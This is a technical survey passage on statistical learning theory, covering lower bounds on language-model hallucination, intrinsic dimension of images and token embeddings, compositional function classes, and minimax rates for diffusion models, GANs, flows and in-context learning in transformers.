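- The model is approximately calibrated. Among statements that it generates with a given probability, the average true probability is about the same.

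The missing mass is the total probability that a new document states a true fact absent from the training data. A calibrated model must give about this much probability to unseen statements. Most unseen statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the missing mass from the training data alone. If we remove one document at random, the chance that its fact appears in no other document equals the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. The removed document is much like a new one, so this share estimates the probability that the next document states a new fact. A model can memorise the facts that appear once. They matter here because they indicate how many others never appeared.

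With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true / false) − 6.2/√n

where "true / false" is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. Suppose that a million documents each report what someone ate for lunch, half of the facts appear once, and there are a million false statements for every true one. The last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062, so a perfectly calibrated model invents at least 49% of the lunches it reports.

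Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all others. If s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

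Here w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold. For birthdays, w = 364. With s = 0.2 and 100 million training examples, the second and third terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate in this case is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 10,000 examples, however, the third term is 0.9 and the bound is negative, so it gives no information.

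Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. If δ is not zero, we can reduce the training loss by multiplying every probability above the threshold by a suitable constant and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. A flexible enough network should therefore end up with a small δ.

The assumption that unseen statements are equally plausible is more restrictive. It fails for statements about the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day, and it does not apply to arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer. The bound also does not predict many invented references to published articles, since most articles appear in several places online. Kalai and Vempala attribute these errors to other causes, such as limited model capacity. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered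 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, correctly counted the single D, so V3's error also did not come from missing information.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If true statements are rare and unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model will almost certainly hallucinate if it innovates, whether or not it is calibrated. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which drops the assumption about expected frequencies, becomes useless as n grows, so it left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not weaken as n grows. More data can help only if the model then gives less probability to unseen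 statements.

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it otherwise replies "I don't know". Further training can make a model more likely to decline, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raised a model's score.

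The bound on arbitrary facts limits what a model can learn from text for nearly all random assignments of facts, not just in the worst case. But it has little effect on average loss. Not knowing a birthday adds log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, to the total loss compared with a predictor that knows it. Spread over a text of a thousand tokens, this is less than 0.01 bits per token. A model can therefore be very close to the true distribution, as measured by the training loss, and still get the birthday wrong.

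## Structure in data that permits faster learning

Stone's rate applies to a whole class of functions, and a narrower class can have a faster rate. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument therefore fails if photographs and texts belong to a class that is much easier to learn than smooth functions in general. The two restrictions researchers have studied most are low intrinsic dimension, which limits where the inputs lie, and compositional structure, which limits how the output depends on them.

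### Inputs that fill only a few dimensions

Suppose a camera photographs a teapot on a turntable. Each photograph consists of thousands of brightness values, but only the angle of the teapot changes, so the photographs lie along a curve in the space of images. Their intrinsic dimension is 1. If a lamp also moves up and down, the photographs lie on a surface, and the intrinsic dimension is 2. Smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents are called manifolds. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.

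Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use a definition of dimension that also applies to rough sets. If the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover a set grows like ε^(−m) as ε shrinks, the set has Minkowski dimension m. Halving ε doubles the number of cubes for a smooth curve and quadruples it for a surface. For the Koch curve, a jagged fractal, dividing ε by three multiplies the number by four, so its Minkowski dimension is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26.

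Their theorem concerns regression with normal noise. The inputs have d coordinates but lie in a set of Minkowski dimension below m, and the regression function has smoothness p. Take the ReLU network of a suitable size that best fits the sample. For large n, its squared error is, with probability close to 1, at most a constant times

n^(−2p/(2p+m)) × (1 + log n)²

The ambient dimension d no longer appears in the exponent. Nakada and Imaizumi also prove that no estimator has a better exponent in the worst case.

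Stone's local average explains the improvement. If the inputs lie evenly on an m-dimensional surface, a window of width h around one of them contains about n·h^m examples instead of n·h^d. With a million examples, m = 2 and h = 0.1, the window contains about 10,000, however large d is. The rest of the earlier calculation stays the same, so m replaces d in the rate.

Nakada and Imaizumi note that simple methods such as nearest-neighbour and kernel methods also learn at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension, as long as the data lie on a smooth manifold or have a regular enough distribution. Deep networks keep this fast rate on rougher sets. Low intrinsic dimension alone does not explain why deep networks recognise images much more accurately than these older methods.

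The theorem applies to the best fit, which training may not find. Its constants are also enormous. The parameter count of the proof's network includes a factor of d^m, which is about 4 × 10^37 for images of 784 pixels with m = 13. A better proof might reduce this factor, but the current theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes.

### Data near a low-dimensional set

Sensor noise disturbs every pixel separately, so real photographs do not lie exactly on a thin surface. In *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore ignore some inputs with a small total probability τ and count the cubes of side r needed to cover the rest. If this count is written as r^(−p), the exponent p is the effective Minkowski dimension for that τ and r. Ignoring these inputs adds at most a constant multiple of τ to the squared error, because the true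 function and the network's output are both bounded.

Their main example is a normal distribution whose spread shrinks exponentially from one direction to the next, with standard deviations such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on. It extends in all d directions, so its ordinary dimension is d. But at a resolution of 0.1 only the first four directions matter, and at 0.001 only the first ten. A larger sample allows a finer resolution, so the effective dimension grows with n, but only in proportion to √(log n). Going from a million examples to a trillion multiplies the effective dimension by about 1.4.

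The Minkowski dimension also does not reflect how much of the data each region contains. In *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families*, Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024) replace it with an entropic dimension, which is never larger and can be smaller when most of the data lie in part of the set. They prove the corresponding rate for networks and extend it beyond normal noise, for example to yes-or-no outputs whose probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

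### The measured dimension of photographs

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows like r^m. If doubling r includes eight times as many images, the data are locally three-dimensional.

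The table gives their estimates for three data sets. The estimates vary with the number of neighbours used, which ranges from 3 to 20. The last two columns show how many times larger a sample must be to halve the root mean squared error, according to Stone's formula with p = 2.

| Data set | Ambient dimension | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Factor for the ambient dimension | Factor for the intrinsic dimension |
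|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 4 × 10^118 | 45–360 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 10^463 | 360–33,000 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 10^22,657 | 33,000–12 million |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues fixed all but ten of an image generator's 128 noise inputs, so that the generated images had a dimension of at most 10. The estimates came out close to 10. Other estimators did less well in their preliminary tests, and the choice of estimator matters. Nakada and Imaizumi tried three, which gave 37, 13 and 29 for MNIST and 9, 26 and 28 for CIFAR-10. The first estimator's results imply that handwritten digits vary in about four times as many ways as photographs of objects, which is hard to believe.

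An estimate of dimension also describes the data at only one scale. In 43 dimensions, an image's twentieth-nearest neighbor is typically only about 7% farther away than its nearest. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images therefore give no information about how photographs vary at much smaller distances.

Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained networks to distinguish generated pictures of two dog breeds, varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's noise inputs. When more inputs varied, the networks needed more examples to reach the same test error. Changing the picture size between 16 by 16 and 256 by 256 pixels made little difference, but this resizing only copies or drops pixels, so it is a weak test of the effect of extra dimensions that carry their own information. On real images, networks generally needed more examples for data sets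 with a higher estimated dimension, but not always. Pope and colleagues conclude that other features of the data matter too.

Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of examples needed, but even the lower estimates of it may be too high to explain how well image models learn. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, start from an earlier estimate of 19 for ImageNet. For densities with smoothness p = 2, the total variation distance then falls like n^(−2/23), so making it ten times smaller takes more than 10^11 times as many examples. A rate of n^(−1/4) would require p = 9.5. They point out that the errors of real image models fall faster than this.

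### Token embeddings

For text, the manifold hypothesis usually concerns embeddings, the vectors that represent single tokens in a language model. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the embeddings of four open models: GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

Robinson and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token against the logarithm of r. Near any point of a manifold without strong curvature, this graph is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. They found statistically significant changes of slope at 33 to 68 tokens per model, or about one token in a thousand. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. The estimated dimension also varied greatly within a model. In Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimate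 of 9 or less at small distances, and another quarter had 220 or more.

The test is valid only below a certain distance, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens. If they set this distance too high, the embeddings could still form a manifold, but a strongly curved one. They expect prompts containing the irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they did not test this.

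Their result undermines theorems that assume a smooth manifold of one fixed dimension, but it does not contradict the theorem of Nakada and Imaizumi, which allows rough sets. It also concerns the vectors that training produces for single tokens, not the distribution of texts that the model has to learn.

### Sums of one-variable functions

Restricting the target function, and not just the inputs, can speed up learning much more. Stone began this line of work in 1985 with additive functions, which have the form

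f(x) = μ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

If every component has smoothness p, the optimal root mean squared error for each component is of order n^(−p/(2p+1)), as in one dimension. Estimating f₁ near a given value of x₁ requires examples with a similar x₁, but their other coordinates can be anything. With 100,000 examples and 100 coordinates, about 10,000 examples lie within a range of width 0.1 in any one coordinate, while a 100-dimensional window of that width is almost certainly empty. The other 99 components act like extra noise, but fitting all the components together removes it. The components' errors add up, so the total squared error grows roughly in proportion to d, not exponentially.

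If the true function is not additive, Stone's estimates converge at the same rate to the closest additive function, which may be a useless approximation. Suppose the true function is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For any fixed x₁, the function's average over x₂ is zero, and vice versa, so the closest additive function is zero everywhere. Recognising a cat similarly depends on combinations of pixels, so an additive model of pixel values would detect cats poorly.

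### Functions built in steps

Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, studied a class that allows such combinations. It starts with smooth functions of at most t weighted sums of the inputs. Further functions are then built up in levels. Each level applies smooth functions of t variables to results from the previous level and adds up the outcomes. Additive functions already belong to the class with t = 1, as *Deep Quantile Regression* (2021) points out. Bauer and Kohler proved that the best fit among suitable networks has a squared error of order

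(log n)³ × n^(−2p/(2p+t))

The exponent contains the number of variables in a single step and not the number of inputs.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a more general theorem for functions that are a chain of steps g₀, g₁, …, g_q, each applied to the results of the one before. Each component of step i depends on at most tᵢ variables and has smoothness pᵢ. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error of the best fit is the largest of the terms

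n^(−2pᵢ*/(2pᵢ*+tᵢ)), where pᵢ* = pᵢ × min(pᵢ₊₁, 1) × … × min(p_q, 1)

The hardest step determines the rate for the whole function. The rate depends on the adjusted smoothness pᵢ* because later steps can magnify earlier errors. For example, the square root has smoothness ½, and near zero it turns an error of 0.01 into one of 0.1. A step with smoothness of at least 1 has a bounded slope, so it multiplies errors by at most a constant and does not change the rate's exponent.

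Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no estimator has a better exponent over this class, provided that each step depends on no more variables than the smallest earlier stage of the chain supplies. The theorem that networks attain this rate requires most of the possible weights to be zero. Kohler and Langer showed in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019) that ordinary fully connected networks attain the same rate.

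Both results apply to networks that fit the sample as well as possible. If training stops far short of the best fit, the shortfall dominates the error. Schmidt-Hieber proves that this is unavoidable for the networks in the theorem.

### A tree with 1,024 inputs

Suppose a function combines 1,024 inputs in pairs, then combines the 512 results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes ten levels and 1,023 functions of two variables. If each has smoothness p = 2, the exponent for the squared error is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. For a general function of 1,024 variables with the same smoothness, the exponent is 4/(4 + 1,024), or about 0.004.

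Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million examples give a squared error of 0.0001 with the tree structure and 0.95 without it. Halving the root mean squared error takes 8 times as many examples with the tree and about 5 × 10^154 times without it. The learner does not need to know which inputs belong together, because the theorem covers every arrangement.

The constants also matter here. If each function can double an error in its inputs, an error at the lowest level can grow 512-fold through the nine levels above. For a million examples, the factor (log n)³ is about 2,600, which raises the bound from 0.0001 to 0.26. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the logarithmic factors come from the method of proof.

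### Why a fixed kernel does not adapt

Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods learn faster when the data have low intrinsic dimension, but generally not when the target function is a composition of simpler functions. Schmidt-Hieber proved that networks learn functions of the form h(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of smoothness p, with a squared error of order n^(−2p/(2p+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For the same functions, estimators that add up wavelets (localised waves) cannot do better than n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

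If a function of two inputs depends only on their sum, it has the same value at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). A local average around the first point excludes the second because it is too far away. A network can compute the sum in its first layer, so that later layers receive the same input for both points.

Someone who knew that only the sum mattered could choose a kernel that compares sums. The difficulty arises when the relevant combination of inputs is unknown. A kernel method with a fixed kernel predicts a weighted sum of the training y-values, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Statisticians call such methods linear estimators. The following argument shows why they learn some compositional classes slowly:

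1. If a linear estimator has some expected squared error on each of two targets, its error on the average of the two targets is at most the larger of these errors.
2. Its worst-case error over a class is therefore just as large over all averages of functions in that class.
3. Averages of functions that each depend on one weighted sum, with different weights, can vary in many directions at once. They form a much larger class, which is harder to learn.

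Stone's additive splines are also linear estimators, but the average of two additive functions is still additive, so the argument does not apply to them.

*On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* (Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) proves a limit on Gaussian process regression, a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. For targets of the form h(f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)), every Gaussian process with mean zero learns more slowly than the minimax rate, by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size n. Deep Gaussian processes, which apply one process to the output of another, can do better, so the advantage comes from learning the intermediate steps and is not unique to neural networks.

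In *Minimax Optimality of Convolutional Neural Networks for Infinite Dimensional Input-Output Problems*, Nishimura and Suzuki (2024) found a similar gap for functions with infinitely many inputs, most of which have little influence. Convolutional networks have a smaller worst-case error than any linear estimator because they can learn which inputs matter.

### The case that real targets are compositional

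These theorems help explain the success of large models only if real targets have this structure. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that they must. A yes-or-no function of 784 black-or-white pixels has 2^784, or about 10^236, possible inputs, so describing an arbitrary function of this kind takes that many bits. Any function that people or computers can actually evaluate must have a much shorter description. Long addition, for example, requires only a table for adding digits and a rule for carrying. The essay cites work by Poggio and colleagues, who call this property compositionality (also known as compositional sparsity).

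Any process that a computer could simulate in a reasonable time is a composition of steps that each combine a few bits, which supports the argument. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, goes further and proposes that deep learning performs something like a tractable search for programs. The essay describes this as a hypothesis that many researchers share but nobody has yet made precise.

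A short program can be learned from few examples if computing time is unlimited. Suppose that a program of L bits produces the labels without noise, and that the learner picks any L-bit program that matches the whole sample. A program that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs matches n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). There are at most 2^L programs of length L, so the chance that any such wrong program matches is at most 2^L × e^(−εn). This bound falls to 1% when n is about (0.69L + 4.6)/ε, which does not depend on the number of inputs.

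We can apply this to the tree with 1,024 inputs if every input and intermediate result is 0 or 1. Each of the 1,023 functions is then one of 16 possibilities, which takes 4 bits to specify, and the arrangement of the inputs takes about 7,700 bits. The total is about 11,800 bits, so roughly 820,000 examples are enough for an error of at most 1%. An arbitrary function of 1,024 such inputs would take 2^1,024, or about 10^308, bits to describe.

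But even when composition removes the statistical obstacle, a computational one can remain. No computer could search through 2^11,800 candidates, and a gradual search can fail completely. Some of these trees compute whether an unknown subset of the inputs contains an odd number of 1s. If the inputs are independent coin tosses, a candidate with the wrong subset is right exactly half the time, even if its subset differs from the correct one by a single input, so its score doesn't show that it is close. Encryption is also a composition of simple steps, designed so that nobody can learn to reverse it from examples.

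### Are more measurements a curse?

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the phrase "curse of dimensionality", arguing that extra measurements are extra data, which should not be a curse. *The blessing of dimensionality*, a blog post from more than 20 years ago that Gelman repeated in 2026, gives the example of a spectrum, which is better measured at 100 wavelengths than at 50 or 10. The wavelengths have an order, and in other problems the measurements have names or belong to groups. A multilevel model estimates how much the effects within a group vary, and can do so more accurately when the group has more members.

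This is consistent with Stone's theorems. Extra measurements can't make a given target harder to predict in principle, because an estimator doesn't have to use them. The minimax error rises with d because the class of possible targets grows to include functions that depend on the new measurements in arbitrary ways.

Stone's class of smooth functions also does not account for the order and grouping that Gelman describes. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way would change neither the class nor the bound, but a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, would lose much of its advantage. The minimax bound assumes a learner who knows nothing about how the coordinates relate to one another, whereas people who build image models know a good deal about this.

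### An assumption chosen to fit the success

One can object that researchers assume compositional structure because networks succeed, and then use that structure to explain the success. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* concedes that its case depends on "forcing opportunistic assumptions onto the real-world". Schmidt-Hieber says only that hidden hierarchical structure is conceivable in many of the problems where networks do well. Nakada and Imaizumi think real regression functions are unlikely to have the specific forms that some of these theorems require.

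The assumption is also harder to test than low intrinsic dimension, which one can estimate from the inputs. Kolmogorov and Arnold's theorem implies that every continuous function is a composition of sums and functions of one variable, but those functions can be extremely rough. A target is easy to learn when its steps depend on few variables and are also smooth. No standard method measures either property for an unknown function.

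The objection is a good reason not to treat compositional structure as a proven explanation, but it is not a good defense of premise 4. If a model predicts fresh examples accurately after training on far fewer examples than the worst case requires, the target is easier to learn than the worst case. Test results alone can therefore show that real data have helpful structure without identifying that structure.

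### Sparse priors over distributions

Most of these theorems concern regression, but intrinsic dimension also sets the rate for generative models, including diffusion models. For learning whole distributions, Goyal and Póczos replace the worst case with an average over a prior, which gives each possible distribution a probability of being the true one.

Stone's lower bound treats a smooth density and the same density with thousands of undetectable bumps as equally serious candidates. If the bumpy versions are very improbable, an estimator can safely choose the smooth one. Goyal and Póczos define a sparse dimension k, which is roughly the number of parameters needed to distinguish a plausible distribution from other plausible distributions near it. They prove that the best possible average error from n samples, measured in total variation distance, is of order √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor.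 The upper bound assumes that the probabilities any two candidate distributions give to the same outcome have a bounded ratio. The lower bound also holds for the Wasserstein distance.

At this rate, halving the error takes about four times as many examples, however many pixels the images have. If k were 12,288, one parameter for each brightness value in a 64 by 64 colour image, an error of 0.1 would take about 1.2 million images, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the patterns of bumps in the minimax proofs, k is infinite.

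Goyal and Póczos assume that the learner knows the prior exactly and do not show how to find it. For photographs, knowing which distributions are plausible is a large part of what a model has to learn. They also do not estimate k for any real data set, so their theorem describes a way photographs could be easy to learn but does not establish that they are.

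## Generative models that reach the minimax rate, and whether training gets them there

Structure in the data helps only if the models people use can exploit it. Theorists have tried to show that they can by proving that diffusion models, transformers and other familiar designs are minimax optimal. A minimax optimal model's worst-case error over a stated class falls as fast with the sample size n as that of the best possible estimator, usually up to a logarithmic factor.

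Minimax optimality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. On Stone's class of smooth densities, even the best estimator converges very slowly in high dimension, so an optimal model does too. Stone's kernel estimator is also minimax optimal on this class, but people don't use it to generate photographs.

### Removing noise as regression

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Training goes in the opposite direction. It takes an image x₀, with brightness values between −1 and 1, and mixes it with noise:

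x = a·x₀ + σ·z

Here z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and a² + σ² = 1. When σ is near 0, the image is almost intact, and when σ is near 1, almost nothing of it remains.

To remove noise, the model needs the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density of noisy images. It points towards more probable images. A short calculation gives

score at x = (a·E[x₀|x] − x) / σ²

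The only unknown on the right is E[x₀|x], the average of the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probabilities given x. This is a regression function, so a network can learn it by least squares. The network takes a noisy image and estimates the original, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let a = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. If the noisy value is 0.2, the original was 1 with probability 0.71, so E[x₀|x] is 0.417. The score is (0.8 × 0.417 − 0.2)/0.36, or about 0.37. It is positive, so the next step tends to move the pixel towards 1.

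In 2023, Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, worked out how accurate the generated distribution is. They assume that the true density has smoothness p on a cube, stays between two positive constants there, and is especially smooth near the edges. Their estimator is the ReLU network that best fits the training objective among networks with a limited number of nonzero weights. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the argument runs as follows:

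1. A network with N nonzero weights can approximate the score with a squared error of about N^(−2p/d), as for any function of smoothness p.
2. Fitting N weights to n images adds a squared error of about N/n.
3. The two are equal when N = n^(d/(2p+d)), which gives a squared error of n^(−2p/(2p+d)).
4. Errors in the score push the generated image off course at every step. A theorem of Girsanov bounds the resulting total variation distance by the square root of the accumulated squared error, which gives n^(−p/(2p+d)).

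This is Stone's rate, and Oko and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better exponent. Making unlimited noisy copies of each image during training does not beat this limit, because the copies all come from the same n images.

The bound includes a factor of (log n)^8, which exceeds a billion for a million images. Even if the density were so smooth that the rate was close to n^(−1/2), the bound, ignoring constants, would drop below 1 only for n above about 10^29. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the theorem describes how the error eventually falls but gives no useful guarantee for any existing data set.

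### Errors over short distances

The optimal rate is faster in Wasserstein distance. A model that misses a bump of width h and height h^p misplaces some probability, but only by a distance of about h, so the Wasserstein error is about h^p × h. With h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), the width of the largest undetectable bump, this equals n^(−(p+1)/(2p+d)). In the earlier case of 100,000 examples in six dimensions, h is 0.32, so an error of 0.1 in the density becomes an error of only about 0.03 in Wasserstein distance.

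Oko and colleagues prove that diffusion models can come arbitrarily close to this exponent, but their proof changes the training. They divide the noise levels into a number of ranges proportional to log n and train a separate network for each. Heavy noise blurs out fine detail, so a small network is enough there, and its estimation error is small. Light noise leaves fine detail that is hard to learn, but errors there can move an image only a short distance. Ordinary diffusion models use one network for all noise levels. Oko and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary training may have a similar effect, since practitioners sometimes give more weight to heavy noise.

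Work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) puts the two rates into one formula. A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the critic, which looks for a function whose average differs between real and generated images. If the critic may use any function with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference it can find is the total variation distance. If it may use any function with a slope of at most 1, the largest difference is the Wasserstein distance. Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses*, and Liang (2021), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, studied critics of any smoothness t. The optimal rate is the slower of n^(−1/2) and

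n^(−(p+t)/(2p+d))

Setting t to 0 gives the total variation rate, and setting it to 1 gives the Wasserstein rate. Once t reaches d/2, the rate is n^(−1/2) in any dimension. For a 64 by 64 colour image, this requires restricting the critic to functions with 6,144 bounded derivatives, which miss nearly all fine detail. A dimension-free rate may therefore reflect a distance that is insensitive to fine detail rather than a distribution that is easy to learn. The guarantees for GANs also assume that training exactly solves the game between the two networks, which is notoriously difficult in practice.

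### Copying can be optimal too

When the dimension d is above 2, a generator that only repeats its n training examples has a Wasserstein error of order n^(−1/d). Park, Moon and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss*, list this as the best possible rate when the distribution need not be smooth. Copying the training set therefore achieves the minimax rate over the class of all distributions on a cube.

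Copying the training data is a poor strategy when the density is smooth. The upper estimate of the intrinsic dimension of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 is d = 26. At that dimension, halving the Wasserstein error by copying requires 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many images. If the density has smoothness p = 2, the best estimator needs only 2^10, or 1,024, times as many.

### Flat planes, curved surfaces and captions

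Oko and colleagues prove that a diffusion model can adapt to a low intrinsic dimension if the data lie on an m-dimensional plane inside the d-dimensional space. The Wasserstein exponent is then (p + 1)/(2p + m), again up to an arbitrarily small loss, so it depends on m instead of d.

Photographs don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that the data fill a cube in a flat plane. Under that assumption, the average of any two possible images is also a possible image, but averaging two photographs of a teapot at different angles produces a double exposure.

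*Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in One-Step Flow-Based Generative Models* (Yakovlev, 2026) allows the data to lie near a curved surface. Each image is a smooth function of m hidden numbers, plus a little normal noise in every pixel. The theorem concerns one-step flows, which are related to diffusion models but faster. In a common version, a flow connects noise z to an image x₀ by the straight path (1 − t)·z + t·x₀, with t running from 0 to 1. The average velocity of all paths through a point at time t is E[x₀ − z | position at time t], which is another regression function. An ordinary flow model follows this velocity in many small steps, whereas a one-step model learns to go from noise to image in a single jump. Its training objective adds a penalty when the jump is inconsistent with the velocities along the way.

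The table compares the guarantees for p = 2 and dimension 26, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the one-step flow, p is the smoothness of the surface, not of a density, and the guarantee uses a version of Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances.

| Method | Distance | Error falls like | Factor in n to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, d = 26 | Total variation | n^(−p/(2p+d)) | 33,000 |
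| Diffusion, plane with m = 26 | Wasserstein | n^(−(p+1)/(2p+m)) | 1,024 |
| Repeating the sample, d = 26 | Wasserstein | n^(−1/d) | 67 million |
| One-step flow, surface with m = 26 | Squared-distance Wasserstein | n^(−p/(5p+2m)) | 2.1 billion |

Yakovlev does not prove that the one-step rate is optimal, and a better proof may well improve it. The constants are a more serious problem because they grow exponentially with 1/σ⁴, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the data, although they grow only polynomially with the number of pixels. For σ = 0.1, the exponential factor is about e^10,000 if the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1.

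Most image models also take a caption. Park and colleagues found the best rate that any conditional generator can achieve when similar captions have similar distributions of images. Suppose k numbers describe a caption, and the Wasserstein distance between two captions' image distributions is at most proportional to the distance between the captions. An estimator can then pool images with nearby captions, just as Stone's local average pools nearby examples. For images of dimension d above 2, halving the error multiplies the required n by

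2^k × 2^(2 + (d − 2)/(p + 1))

The second factor is the factor for images without captions. With k = 10, d = 26 and p = 2, the product is about a million. The result holds however unevenly the captions are distributed, but it is a worst-case limit and does not concern trained networks. In the worst case, each neighbourhood of captions can have images unrelated to those of the other neighbourhoods. In real data, what a network learns about "red" from pictures of cars also helps with pictures of hats.

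### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. For instance, a model given "Paris: France, Rome: Italy, Madrid:" continues with "Spain". This is called in-context learning. A pretrained model that does it is an estimator, and the prompt is its sample.

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, studied a simplified transformer. A deep network turns each input into N features, and one attention layer combines the features with the outputs in the prompt to make a prediction. Pretraining uses T regression tasks, each with its own unknown function and n noisy examples. For functions of smoothness p, the expected squared error on a new task is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

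N^(−2p/d) + N/n + N²/T

The first term is the error from using only N features. The second comes from estimating N coefficients from n examples in the prompt, and the third from learning the N × N weights of the attention layer from T tasks. If p = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, then with N = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 pretraining tasks each term is about 0.01, which is Stone's rate for 10,000 examples.

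A pretrained transformer can do better than Stone's rate appears to allow. Suppose every task is a weighted sum of the same basic functions, which have only smoothness 1, but the weights shrink as quickly as they would for functions of smoothness 4. In four dimensions, a learner who knows only that the target has smoothness 1 faces a squared error of n^(−1/3), or 0.1 for a thousand examples. After enough pretraining, the transformer reaches n^(−2/3), or 0.01. This is consistent with Stone's result because the earlier tasks have revealed the basic functions and so narrowed the class of possible targets.

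However, the theorem by Kim and colleagues requires about n^3.7 tasks, or 10^11 in this example. Their lower bound shows only that about a thousand are necessary, so the true requirement could be far smaller.

*Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, by Goyal and Póczos, assumes that the learner already knows which distributions are plausible. Pretraining can supply this kind of knowledge, at least for regression. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) draw each task from a prior. With a known prior, the best prediction on average is the posterior mean, which averages the predictions of all possible functions according to how well they fit the prompt. They prove that, with enough pretraining tasks and no other information about the prior, the best fit among large enough transformers comes as close as desired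 to the posterior mean.

The transformer then adapts to the difficulty of a task. The prior mixes functions of different smoothness that depend on different numbers r of weighted sums of the inputs. For a new task of smoothness p, the squared error falls like n^(−2p/(2p+r)), even though the model is not given p or r. The same rate holds, within limits, if tasks occur with different frequencies than in pretraining. It does not extend to kinds of task that pretraining never produces.

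Ma and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average error, whereas Stone's theorems bound only the worst case. Even an estimator that knows the distribution of the new tasks cannot achieve a better rate on average, because their prior produces functions with random detail at every scale. A typical function is therefore about as hard to learn as the worst one. Knowing a prior speeds up learning only if the prior favours functions with some pattern.

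They tested the theory on a 24-layer transformer similar to GPT-2 medium, using prompts of 30 examples with five input coordinates and r = 1. Its error on new functions fell as their smoothness rose from 2 to 4, and the logarithm of the error was roughly proportional to the exponent in the theorem. Changing the distribution of tasks made little difference. Training found a good in-context learner in this small case, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will do so in general.

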